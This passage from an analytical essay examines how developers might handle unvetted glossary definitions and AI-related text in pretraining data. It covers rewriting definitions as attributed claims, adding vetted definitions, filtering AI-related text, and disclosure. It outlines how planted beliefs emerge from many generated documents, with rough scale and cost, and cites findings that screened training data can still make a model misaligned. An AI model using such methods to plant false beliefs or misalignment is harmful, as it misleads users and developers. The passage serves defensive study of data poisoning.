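A developer could also rewrite the definition as a report. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to drop, keep or clean each passage of a web page. Cleaning can mean deleting useless lines, repairing the text, or adding explanations that make it more educational. Another model checked that each rewrite in the training examples lost no information and introduced no false facts. That check compares the rewrite with the original page, so a private definition would pass it, perhaps with an explanation added.

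The same tools could turn "Drellance is a chatbot's growing tendency to..." into "This glossary uses 'drellance' for a chatbot's growing tendency to...". This would keep the word and make it clear that someone had stipulated its meaning. A developer who already rewrites pages would need little extra work to do this. It is unclear whether the model would learn the attribution or, as with the negations, only the claim.

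### Adding vetted definitions

Developers could also leave the glossaries as they are and add better definitions. The first edition of the EU-U.S. terminology has 65 terms, and one page about each would have as little effect as one page from a private glossary. A developer would need about 2,000 varied documents per term, or 130,000 in total, to reach the lower end of the range at which planted beliefs emerged. Generating them would cost roughly $260 at the price Slocum and colleagues reported.

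The obstacle is disagreement among vetted sources rather than money. They define words such as "agent" differently, and a developer who generated documents from only one list would favour that list's definitions simply by repeating them. It would be fairer to include several lists and name the body behind each definition, so that the model learns that the word has several senses. Developers would also need a licence to use some standards, since ISO restricts copying.

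Vetted definitions mostly cover words that already appear often in ordinary text, and models are least likely to learn private redefinitions of those words. Committees won't define invented words such as "drellance". Adding vetted text would be more useful for technical terms that have a standard meaning but appear on few web pages.

### Filtering text about AI

Some people want developers to change the whole mix of text about AI used in pretraining. To prevent the self-fulfilling misalignment described earlier, they would filter out much of the writing on AI safety, general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines, and add many generated stories in which AI systems help people. People could still write about the dangers, but developers would keep that writing out of pretraining.

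Experiments by Tice and colleagues give this some support, although adding positive documents reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text did. Removing text also has bigger drawbacks. A blocklist that removed the same share of the 20.7-trillion-token JoyAI corpus as theirs did of their own data would take out about 1.9 trillion tokens. A model trained on the rest would presumably know less about how AI works and be less useful to people who study its risks.

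A filter of this kind also selects by subject, so it would remove good terminology, such as the EU-U.S. terminology, along with bad, such as the drellance glossary. Screening for harmful passages wouldn't be enough either, because Balcells Obeso and others at Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

A company that curates its own training data also has a conflict of interest. It may remove criticism of AI and add stories about kind AI systems purely for safety, but the result would look much the same if it were protecting its reputation. The added stories would also be unvetted unless outsiders reviewed them, and they would far outnumber the pages of any private glossary.

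A narrower filter would avoid some of these drawbacks. Text about a particular model is more likely to affect that model than text about chatbots in general, so a developer could review pages that assign traits to its own models by name and leave the rest alone. The developer could also publish the stories it adds so others could object to them.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely find out whether a company does any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic list their sources by category, which doesn't reveal how much weight a reference page gets or whether the model trains on source labels. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* notes that even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose what is in their datasets, and that disclosure is becoming less common as the datasets grow.

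The Olmo 3 developers are an exception because they published their filters in enough detail for Graf and colleagues to rerun them on pages of their own.

No developer appears to have published a rule for handling unvetted definitions. A company could help a good deal without releasing its corpus by publishing what share of it consists of definition pages and letting people check whether it includes a given site. A glossary's author, or anyone who objected to its definitions, could then find out whether a model had trained on it.
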